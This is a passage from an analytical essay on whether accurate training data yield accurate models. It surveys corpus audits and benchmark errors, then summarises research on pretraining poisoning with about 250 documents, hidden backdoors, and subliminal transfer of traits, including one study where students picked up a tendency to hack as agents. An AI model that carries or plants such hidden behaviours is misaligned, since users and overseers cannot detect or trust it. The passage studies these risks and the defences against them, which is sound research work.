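*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that filters reliably improve results on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, but largely by removing bad text rather than by making the corpus more like the high-quality examples. Some of the improvement may also come from letting test questions into the corpus. In an experiment for *Gaperon* (2025), researchers hid 35 documents containing benchmark questions in a large collection, and the filters that helped models learn most from a given amount of data tended to rank these documents higher.

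A few filters include accuracy in their criteria. Gaperon's own classifier was trained on ratings of general quality, which covered accuracy along with clarity, grammar, depth and other traits, so a clear, well-written falsehood could still score well. Essential AI gave each of its 23.6 billion documents a separate label for "technical correctness", with five levels from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct".

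Essential AI used a 32-billion-parameter model to label a sample of documents, then trained a half-billion-parameter model to reproduce its labels. The small model labelled the whole corpus in about 90,000 hours of processor time. Essential AI tested both models by comparing their labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the large model scored 0.52 for technical correctness on a random set of documents, its lowest score for any of the 12 kinds of label. The small model scored 0.72. These scores measure only agreement between models. No one compared the labels with the facts, so the models could agree on a wrong label if they had all learned the same falsehood from the web.

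A classifier trained on statements that people have marked as true or false may learn how true statements usually look instead of how to tell whether they are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examines TruthfulQA, a test that pairs true answers with false ones. Using only six surface features of the text, a simple classifier could tell the two apart about 69% of the time on random subsets, compared with 50% for guessing. A truth filter trained on such pairs might therefore accept a false document that looks like a typical true answer.

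### The AI Act's standard for errors

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete in view of the system's purpose. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or decides which emergency patients doctors see first. The article doesn't cover a model just because the model is general-purpose.

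The Commission's 2021 proposal required data to be free of errors, which hardly any developer could have achieved. The final wording is more realistic, but it doesn't specify a maximum error rate or how much checking is enough. A company with 20,000 labelled X-rays can pay two radiologists to review every label. But if the company builds its system on someone else's language model, it usually can't examine the pretraining data at all.

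Companies also have longer to prepare than the Act originally allowed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Reading time and sampling

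Nobody could read a whole pretraining corpus. For 15 trillion tokens, assuming 0.75 words per token, 240 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, the sum is:

- 15 trillion × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words
- 11.25 trillion ÷ 240 ≈ 46.9 billion minutes, or 781 million hours
- 781 million ÷ 2,000 ≈ 390,000 working years.

Essential AI's 24 trillion tokens would take 625,000 years to read, and checking a claim usually takes much longer than reading it.

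An auditor can estimate the error rate from a random sample instead. If the true rate is p and the auditor wants to be within a margin m of it with 95% confidence, the number of documents needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

For a 5% error rate and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01², or about 1,825 documents. At half an hour each, one person could check them in about 910 hours, less than half a working year. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so the same sample size would work for a million documents or 15 billion.

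The result would support a weaker version of premise 3, that between 4% and 6% of the documents contain an error. It wouldn't show which unread documents contain errors, and a sample this size will usually miss a falsehood that appears in only a few documents.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor can reach a verdict on every document. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) shows how often that assumption can fail. It used Wikipedia and selected websites to check 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the evidence confirmed fell from 94% to 56%. The share it contradicted stayed below 2%, and it didn't settle the rest.

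*LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model wasn't asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects, but these figures can't show that. If 56% of claims are true, 2% are false and 42% are unknown, the error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. To narrow that range, the auditor needs better evidence rather than a larger sample. A web corpus would probably present the same difficulty, because it is full of minor local events, small companies and private individuals.

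### What published audits have tested

Most published audits of training corpora don't check whether the text is true. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) reports a manual audit of 205 web collections, each in one language or language pair. Volunteers who knew the languages, or could recognize them, read samples and recorded whether the text was in the right language and usable, and whether translations matched. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text. This finding is useful to anyone building a model for a less common language, but the volunteers would have marked a false sentence in good Yoruba as usable.

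Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, used an AI agent for a similar purpose. They gave it access to the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus. The agent could run unlimited counts but open no more than 300 documents per run. Its instructions didn't mention any particular fault. For each problem it found, it wrote a rule that picks out the affected documents, so others can apply the rule later without a language model.

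Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and produced seven distinct rules. A native speaker then labelled documents without knowing which rule had selected them, and the labels supported six of the seven. The largest problem was a machine-generated content farm of 1,408,437 pages, which made up 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. The speaker labelled 19 of its pages, and 74% were defective, compared with 8% of 25 random documents. The corpus's existing filters had let the farm through, and stricter ones would have let through 86.6% of it.

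Letting the agent work independently helped less than its success suggests. When Šuppa and colleagues showed the same model 300 documents with low language-detection scores, it found four rules that the labels supported, for $1.03, while no agent run found more than three. The agent's advantage was that it also measured how common each problem was across the whole corpus.

In both methods, the native speaker judged only the language of each document and whether it was useful. A false but well-written Slovak news story would have counted as a good document.

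*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much spam a corpus contains. The method takes a small sample of documents, finds the strings of characters that recur most often, and uses a language model with web search results to sort those strings by topic. The researchers counted adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and out-of-place phrases as pollution. In tests, counting strings in 0.25% of the documents was 148 times faster than counting them in the full corpus, and the estimates for each category had a relative error of 4.25%.

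The share of polluted text varied widely across the 11 Chinese corpora. Polluted strings made up 83.38% of the Chinese text in OSCAR, 25.41% in mC4 and 0.50% in WuDao, counting strings of at least three Chinese characters. In Common Crawl's Chinese pages, the share was 35.35% in 2021, 34.83% in 2024 and 79.52% in 2026.

The high figures are much more reliable than the low ones. The model that sorted the strings was right 97.32% of the time on test data. Seven of the 11 corpora had less pollution than its error rate of about 2.7%, so their ranking could partly reflect its mistakes. The categories also have little to do with accuracy, since the name of a popular video game counts as pollution and a false medical claim in ordinary language counts as normal content.

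In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing truth by looking for contradictions. They drew 700 random facts from the 1 November 2024 version of the English Wikipedia. Their AI tool searched the encyclopedia for conflicting statements and flagged 44 of the facts. People confirmed conflicts for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence.

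They say "at least" 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact, because the tool may have missed some conflicts. But the sample strictly supports a minimum of only 1.6%, the lower end of the range. In a larger collection they built, over half of the conflicts concerned numbers, and 42% of those involved a difference of exactly one, often in a date.

One conflict concerned François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table dated the title's creation to 1492, 23 years too early. When two statements conflict, at least one is wrong, but an editor has to consult outside sources to find out which. If his biography had given the same wrong date, the search would have found no conflict.

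The clearest test of factual accuracy covered a very small dataset. *SMOL* (2025) provides translations for languages with little online text, and a language model wrote 584 of the original documents. Three people checked each of these for factual errors, explained their ratings and cited sources. Their agreement was high, at 0.82 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The dataset marks a document as containing errors if any of the three found one. A developer can leave those documents out when training a model to answer questions but keep them for translation, where a false sentence may still be a good example.

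The SMOL audit took 1,752 ratings. If three people each rated a sample of 1,825 web documents in the same way, they would produce 5,475 ratings, which is a realistic project for a large developer. But the web documents would be harder to judge, and many might have no sources to check them against.

### Errors in expert answer keys

Errors are hard to remove even from small collections that experts have prepared carefully. FrontierMath is a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems with definite answers, so it has none of the difficulties of fiction or opinion. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organization that runs it, published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

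SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks and uses automated tests to check models' solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were more likely to be faulty. The audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, had flawed tests. It also suggests that checking the tasks many capable models fail is an efficient way to find errors, since those tasks may be wrong rather than difficult. The method won't find errors that the models share with the answer key.

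*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a review of all 400,000 labels in a benchmark of scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Each label puts a document into one of 16 categories, such as letter, invoice or budget. The original release didn't define the categories, so the researchers had to write definitions before they could identify errors. By those definitions, about 10.5% of the labels were incorrect, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

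The best published model agrees with the benchmark's labels 98.8% of the time. If the whole set's 10.5% label error rate also holds for the test portion, the model must match wrong labels on at least 9.3% of the test documents (10.5% minus 1.2%). A high score therefore shows that the model has learned the benchmark's mistakes as well as its correct labels. Larson and Leach also found that about 35% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training portion, which would have made those mistakes easier to learn.

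### AI systems as auditors

The best argument for using AI to check a corpus is that it makes reading all of it affordable. Šuppa and colleagues estimate that having a language model classify short extracts costs $3.42 per thousand documents with their software, or about $0.47 at the basic price per token. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, so classifying an extract from every one would cost between $7 million and $51 million, which a large developer could pay.

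But that price covers only 400 characters of each document and no research. To test accuracy, the auditor would have to extract the claims and look for evidence about each one. If each document contained 20 claims and each claim cost one cent to check, the bill would be $3 billion. Prices may fall, and a developer could save money by, for example, checking only medical pages or checking a claim once when it appears on thousands of sites.

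AI auditors also make many mistakes. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested two automatic checkers on human-labelled claims from biographies, and the checkers were right 83.1% and 84.3% of the time. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), people reviewed 300 claims that automatic checkers had labelled. Where the reviewers agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims that one checker had marked as supported by web evidence, but only 65% of those it had marked as unsupported.

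False alarms are a serious problem when most documents are accurate. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 documents contain an error, and that an AI auditor catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the accurate documents. It will flag 40 documents correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 70% of its flags will be mistakes. If the developer discards everything it flagged, 10 of the remaining 865 documents will contain errors. This lowers the error rate from 5% to about 1.2%, but it also removes a tenth of the accurate text. That might be worthwhile for a developer with plenty of data, but it doesn't establish premise 3.

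An AI auditor's verdict also depends on its training data, the evidence it retrieves and its instructions, any of which can be wrong. *RealCompanion* (2026) used one model to audit a dataset of 1,533 items that another model had helped build. The first instructions to the auditor misdescribed one kind of correct answer and gave no guidance on another kind of material.

The evidence can mislead an auditor too. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims that researchers use to test automatic fact-checkers against Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that other parts of Wikipedia contradict 7.3% of the claims it marks as supported. A fact-checker that relies on the contradicting page will be marked wrong even if that page is right, and one that relies on an incorrect page may get credit for a false verdict.

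People can check a sample of the auditor's verdicts by hand, which avoids an endless series of auditors checking auditors. *RealCompanion* reports a hand check of 119 items that its auditor hadn't flagged, which found no faulty answers. If more than about 2.5% of the unflagged items had been faulty, the check would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. For a web corpus, a hand-checked sample could show how often the auditor misses errors and raises false alarms, and the developer could then correct the estimated error rate for both.

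But the people doing the checking need better evidence than the auditor had. If both had relied on *The Lancet*'s hydroxychloroquine paper before its retraction, their agreement would not have made its figures more trustworthy.

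## Rare and hidden faults that reading the data does not reveal

A corpus can have a low average error rate and still mislead a model badly on one subject. Suppose only 400 of a billion documents discuss a rare drug, and 250 of those give ten times the correct dose. Those 250 errors would add only 0.000025 percentage points to the share of documents with errors, too little for any practical sample to detect, but most of what a model learned about the drug's dose would be wrong.

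Training data can cause a fault even when every document satisfies Premise 3, that the data's content is accurate. Researchers have changed models' behaviour by training them on text with no false statements in it, including gibberish, lists of numbers and accurate sentences about microscopes.

### How few documents it takes

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. If so, larger corpora are safer, because the attacker has to supply more documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger corpora are safer when the number of poisoned documents is fixed instead. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion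 parameters. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each corpus also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, and to leave its behaviour unchanged otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, which rises as text becomes more random, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor didn't work reliably in any model.

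For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. The GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues used more tokens than that in a single update, so random checks on training could easily miss an undeclared addition of this size. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

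Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more harmful behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

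*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the effect of training models on text, planted in public discussions, that favoured one of two possible answers. A model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured answer 55.3% of the time without the poison, 58.3% when the poison was 0.001% of its training tokens, and 73.9% when it was 0.1%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, left about 40% of the effect in that model but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. That is reassuring about larger models, although 1.3 billion parameters is still very small by current standards.

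The number of documents needed may also depend on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison varies with both. But its experiments measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the result on backdoors.

Testing the finished model does not easily replace finding the documents, because a planted fault may rarely appear without its trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers planted an unwanted output, set off by a trigger, in models that handle computer commands. After post-training, prompts without the trigger produced that output in at most 0.06% of samples, and in some tests never. At the highest rate, 1,000 ordinary test prompts would produce it less than once on average.

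### Finding 250 documents among a billion

If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a randomly chosen document has a 1 in 4 million chance of being poisoned. For a 95% chance of including at least one, an auditor needs a sample of n documents, where:

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)ⁿ = 0.95

Checking about 12 million documents at half an hour each would take 6 million hours, or 3,000 working years. A sample of 1,825 documents, enough to estimate an average error rate to within a percentage point, would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of including a poisoned one.

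The size of the corpus hardly affects the sample needed to estimate an average, but it matters a great deal here:

| Documents in the corpus | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one of 250 |
|---|---|
| 12 million | 140,000 |
| 260 million | 3.1 million |
| 1 billion | 12 million |
| 15 billion | 180 million |

At 1,000 tokens per document, the first two rows correspond to the smallest and largest models that Souly and colleagues trained on amounts of data proportional to model size. The same 250 poisoned documents worked in both, but an auditor would need a sample about 22 times as large to find one in the bigger corpus.

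An auditor who finds one poisoned document still has 249 others to find. For a 95% chance that the sample includes all of them, the auditor would have to read 99.98% of the corpus.

An AI auditor could read everything, but it would raise many false alarms. If it caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest, it would flag about a million harmless documents, and only one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned. The developer could delete every flagged document and lose only about a thousandth of the corpus. This might work well for gibberish, which is easy to recognize. It would work much less well for a plausible but wrong drug dose, because the auditor would need reliable evidence about the drug to flag it.

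Targeted search can find rare faults when the auditor knows what to look for. Software could search all billion documents for the name of the rare drug in the example and find the 400 that mention it. A pharmacist could check those in about 200 hours and find all 250 errors. The search would miss documents that misspell the name or use a brand name the auditor didn't think of. Someone also has to choose which drugs to check, and checking 1,000 drugs with 400 documents each would take 100 working years, so the developer would have to concentrate on the subjects where errors do the most harm.

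An auditor looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger phrase. Searching for suspiciously common phrases may not help, because 250 documents are so few. Zhang and colleagues estimated the amount of spam in Chinese corpora from a sample of 0.25% of the documents. A sample of that size would contain fewer than one of the 250 on average. Counting phrases in the whole corpus would include all 250, but many harmless phrases also appear in a few hundred documents.

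Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the corpus and the model. A developer that keeps its corpus can search it again whenever someone discovers a new warning sign. But if it finds the poisoned documents only after training, deleting them won't repair the model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

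Targeted search depends on harmful documents sharing a feature that a reader could recognize, and in subliminal learning they may not. A student model trains on a teacher model's output and picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the output never mentions it.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Traits also passed through code and worked solutions to maths problems, and number sequences could transmit broadly harmful behaviour.

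This worked because the teacher and student were copies of the same model. The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Training the student to predict those numbers shifts its weights in a direction that makes it more like the teacher in other ways too. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, cite a proof by Cloud and colleagues that a single, sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves such a student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

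Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the signal in the numbers depends on meaningful associations that people could learn to read. A teacher that loved cats might write more nines, for instance, because people say that cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student, which should have weakened a signal that depended on such associations. Instead, the change in the student's preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. This doesn't prove that noise is the only cause, but it suggests that much of the signal has no meaning for a reader to find.

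Few developers train models on lists of random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose in March 2026. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects, such as how microscopes magnify small objects. They discarded paraphrases that a second model scored at 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, as well as any containing words related to the animal. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 examples and asked it about its favourite animal.

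For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with sentences that attacked the animal, including one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The table compares each student with one trained on paraphrases from a teacher that had no favourite animal.

| Animal the teacher loved | Increase in preference after unrelated text, in percentage points | Increase after hostile text, in percentage points |
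|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 | – |

A student trained on thousands of attacks on dolphins developed a stronger preference for dolphins, by almost as much as one trained on text about microscopes. Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain this, because hostile paraphrases from the neutral teacher made no significant difference. A second AI judge rejected only about 1% to 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. Among the rejected paraphrases of hostile sentences, the researchers found nine in which the animal-loving teacher had softened or reversed the criticism. They acknowledge that no humans checked how faithful the paraphrases were overall. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect with paraphrases in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,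 and a preference for tigers.

An accuracy audit would have found nothing wrong with the text about microscopes, because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning of a true sentence is also true.

### Data that are harmful only in combination

Checking datasets separately can miss a fault that appears when a developer combines them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, a new student answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

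They attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists provide. In the first dataset, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the student can't learn which of them goes with the German instruction. The clean lists contain the same task without the instruction, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. Training on the first dataset for the same number of steps, without the clean lists, still produced no German.

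The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bird names that had fallen out of use since the 19th century. When the prompt contained the name Michael, adding current bird names paired with other users' names raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. The extra clean data made the backdoor much stronger, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that such data did little to weaken one. An auditor who tested the two datasets separately could approve both and miss the fault in the finished model.

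### How far the effect reaches

Most of the evidence for subliminal learning involves harmless preferences and a teacher and student with the same base model. Even then, the effect varies a lot among the five animals.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of training only LoRA's small added matrices. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 12.9% when it was empty.

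This is good evidence against a general rule that any model passes its traits to any copy of itself. It is less reassuring about commercial fine-tuning, where LoRA is common and a developer may well use the same system prompt throughout. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so their explanation may not cover the experiments on OpenAI's models. They saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe report that students based on the 8-billion-parameter version chose the teacher's favourite animal almost every time. Small differences in the setup evidently matter, which makes it hard to predict whether a given dataset is safe.

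Other researchers have reported more worrying kinds of transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models acquired a backdoor, better letter counting, and a tendency to hack when working as agents, although these results were also sensitive to the precise setup. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report transfer between different models that survived 11 defences applied to the data, so using a different base model may not always prevent it. Nobody has shown how often any of this happens by accident when large commercial models are trained.

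### Tests that look beyond the text

The model's response to harmful examples might identify them when reading can't. Attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, regardless of the example's content. In September 2026, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested three of these methods on three models, with three animals for each (*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*). They ranked the teacher's number sequences by estimated influence, then trained students on different parts of the ranking.

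One method of ranking training examples worked very well for a preference for dogs in a Qwen model. The highest-ranked 30% were enough to reproduce the whole effect, and students trained only on the lowest-ranked examples showed a weaker preference for dogs than the original model. The method was much less effective for elephants in the same model. In an OLMo model, ranking whole examples made almost no difference except for dogs. Ignoring individual tokens during training worked better than removing whole examples, probably because a few tokens scattered through the data carry most of the signal. The most reliable way to find those tokens was to compare the output of several teachers with different animal preferences, but an auditor usually won't have access to such a set of teachers.

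These filters also need to know which trait to look for. Weckbecker and colleagues could ask which examples made a model like dogs because they had chosen dogs themselves. Egan and colleagues removed that requirement in October 2026 with a method called STIFLE. It uses several datasets from the same teacher, on different tasks, and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each dataset.
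2. Record how each copy's weights changed.
3. Look for a change that appears to the same extent in every copy.

A skill such as summarizing news should appear strongly in some copies and weakly in others, while a trait that affects all of the teacher's output should appear in every copy. The method estimates the trait's direction as S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Suppose a trait contributes 1 to the average with a variance of 0.01, and a skill contributes 3 with a variance of 2. The average alone would point mostly to the skill, but dividing by the variance gives 100 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill.

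The auditor can then exaggerate the change and see what the model does. In the tests, a model altered in this way mentioned its favourite animal even when asked about something unrelated, such as the capital of France. Subtracting the right amount of the change removed the preference without harming the model's performance on its task.

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE only on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model, using LoRA. They haven't tested it on backdoors, where the trait appears only in response to a trigger. The method always finds some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The auditor also has to know that all the datasets came from the same teacher, which requires a record of their origin.

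### Knowing which model wrote the data

If harmful text looks the same as harmless text, the identity of the model that wrote it may be the only warning available before training. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the text may still work where content filters fail. For example, a developer that learned that a teacher model loved dolphins could discard that model's paraphrases without finding anything wrong with them.

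A useful record has to include the full prompt as well as the model's name. Clarke and colleagues used the same model to write both of their datasets, and only the instructions differed. GPT-4.1 nano likewise wrote both the neutral paraphrases and those that transmitted a love of dolphins.

Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, propose a longer list that covers hashes of each item, the source material, the generating model and its settings, the prompt, the versions of all the software, and the results of any filtering. They explain that later analysis can't replace such a record because two different processes can produce an identical training example. If the stored data are the same in both cases, no calculation on them can show which process took place.

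They also audited a small private pipeline that generates Japanese speech about handovers between care workers. Its 113 recordings totaled about an hour and a half. The records gave the generating models' general names rather than dated versions, so if a provider had updated a model under the same name, nobody could tell which version had produced a recording. The records for individual recordings also omitted the versions of the speech software and the code, and one prompt used for checking had no version number. If such a small project can keep records this incomplete, a developer that buys millions of synthetic examples probably can't expect better records without asking for them.

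Even a complete record helps only if it's true. A supplier could claim in a signed record that it used a well-tested model when it had used a cheaper one. An honest supplier can be wrong too, for example if it collected text from the web without knowing that a model had written it. The student's developer would also need to know what the teacher had trained on, because the teacher could have picked up a trait from an earlier model.

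Verified inference could remove some of the need for trust, as long as the proof covered the system prompt, since that is where the instruction to love dolphins would be. But at the 803 seconds per proof that Sun and colleagues reported, proving 10,000 examples would take one processor about 93 days.

Even with an accurate record, the developer still has to find out whether the teacher model has an unwanted trait. Asking a model about its favourite animal is easy, but few auditors would think to do it, and thousands of ordinary tests could miss a trait that appears only in response to a trigger. The record is more useful once someone finds a fault in a model, because the developer can then use it to identify which datasets that model generated and which other models trained on them.

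A developer that generates its own training data has the best chance of making this work, because it can log every prompt, keep the exact version of the teacher model and test it as often as it likes. Outside auditors would still depend on the developer to show them the whole log.

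## From data to conclusion: reliance and attribution

Premise 4 is that the conclusion depends on the training data in a way that preserves accuracy. In a written argument, readers can see what supports each conclusion, but a language model's answer comes from weights that every training document has adjusted slightly. An auditor therefore has to find out what an answer depends on before asking whether accuracy is preserved.

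### Do trained models have premises?

Logicians treat a premise as a statement that is either true or false, but a trained model's weights store regularities in how words follow one another, not a list of statements. The model uses the same weights to produce every answer.

The best argument against calling these regularities premises comes from correct guesses. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered "Addis Ababa" when asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died. The training passage that the paper's method ranked as most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The paper suggests that in cases like this the model may have no information about the person and guess from statistical links between names and nationalities.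 If so, the answer was not based on any claim about Shumye.

One argument for auditing premises is that we already judge people's advice by them. A doctor who warns that a drug can disturb the heart's rhythm may have forgotten where she learned it, but her advice still depends on that claim and fails if the claim is false. Models may also represent truth in some form. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) lists several studies that found patterns in models' internal activity that correlate with whether a statement is true.

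Researchers can test whether a model depends on particular sentences by removing them from its training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed many sentences that mentioned only one half. Of 3,221 facts whose two halves appeared together at least ten times, the first model knew 20.5%, or about 660. The second model didn't know 261 of those, so the first model's knowledge of them depended on the removed sentences roughly as a conclusion depends on a premise. The second model still knew the other 400 or so, perhaps from indirect evidence or from sentences that the filter missed.

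An auditor can ask whether any claim in an answer is true, and whether the model would have answered differently if its training data had been different, without settling the philosophical question. Because training isn't deduction, experiments are needed to find out whether training on true documents leads to true answers.

### Training on contradictory data

Models trained on data that contain errors can still reach correct conclusions. Real corpora contain both errors and corrections, and models often give the correct version. To test when this happens, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another a single false rule for each type of problem produced all of them.

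Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the right solution and to one wrong solution. This pairwise test favours the right solution whenever the error can take several forms. Suppose there are 12 possible errors, the average in Krestnikov's main corpus, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the right solution 50% of the probability and each error about 4.2%. The right solution is then 12 times as probable as any single error, so it wins every comparison even though the model does not favour correct solutions overall.

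Krestnikov's measure adds up all the possible errors instead:

share = P(right) ÷ (P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible error)

The model in the example scores exactly 50% on this measure, so only a score above 50% counts as a preference for the right solution. The table gives both measures for the main corpus. The first two columns of results are for random errors and the last is for consistent errors.

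| Parameters | Right solution's share, random errors | Pairwise comparisons won, random errors | Right solution's share, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the right solution got 59% of the probability against random errors, 9 points above chance. The pairwise test suggested a margin of 37 points. The smaller models' low shares don't show that they favored errors, because small models spread probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training. On a second corpus, made by a different program, the right solution was already ahead at 12 million parameters, with 57.6%.

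The right solution had no advantage over consistent errors at any size. Its share was slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text gets more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

The probability a model gives the right answer seems to depend on whether it can predict the error. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov varied how the wrong answer to each problem in the corpus was selected. When the selection was random, the models gave the right solution about 55% to 57% of the probability. When the wrong answer followed from one digit in the problem, a pattern the models could learn, the right solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. Even then, the right solution remained more probable than the wrong answer selected by the pattern. The lower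 share might also reflect less confidence in the arithmetic, since the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

One consistent rule was an exception. It corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct, and the correct solution scored 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

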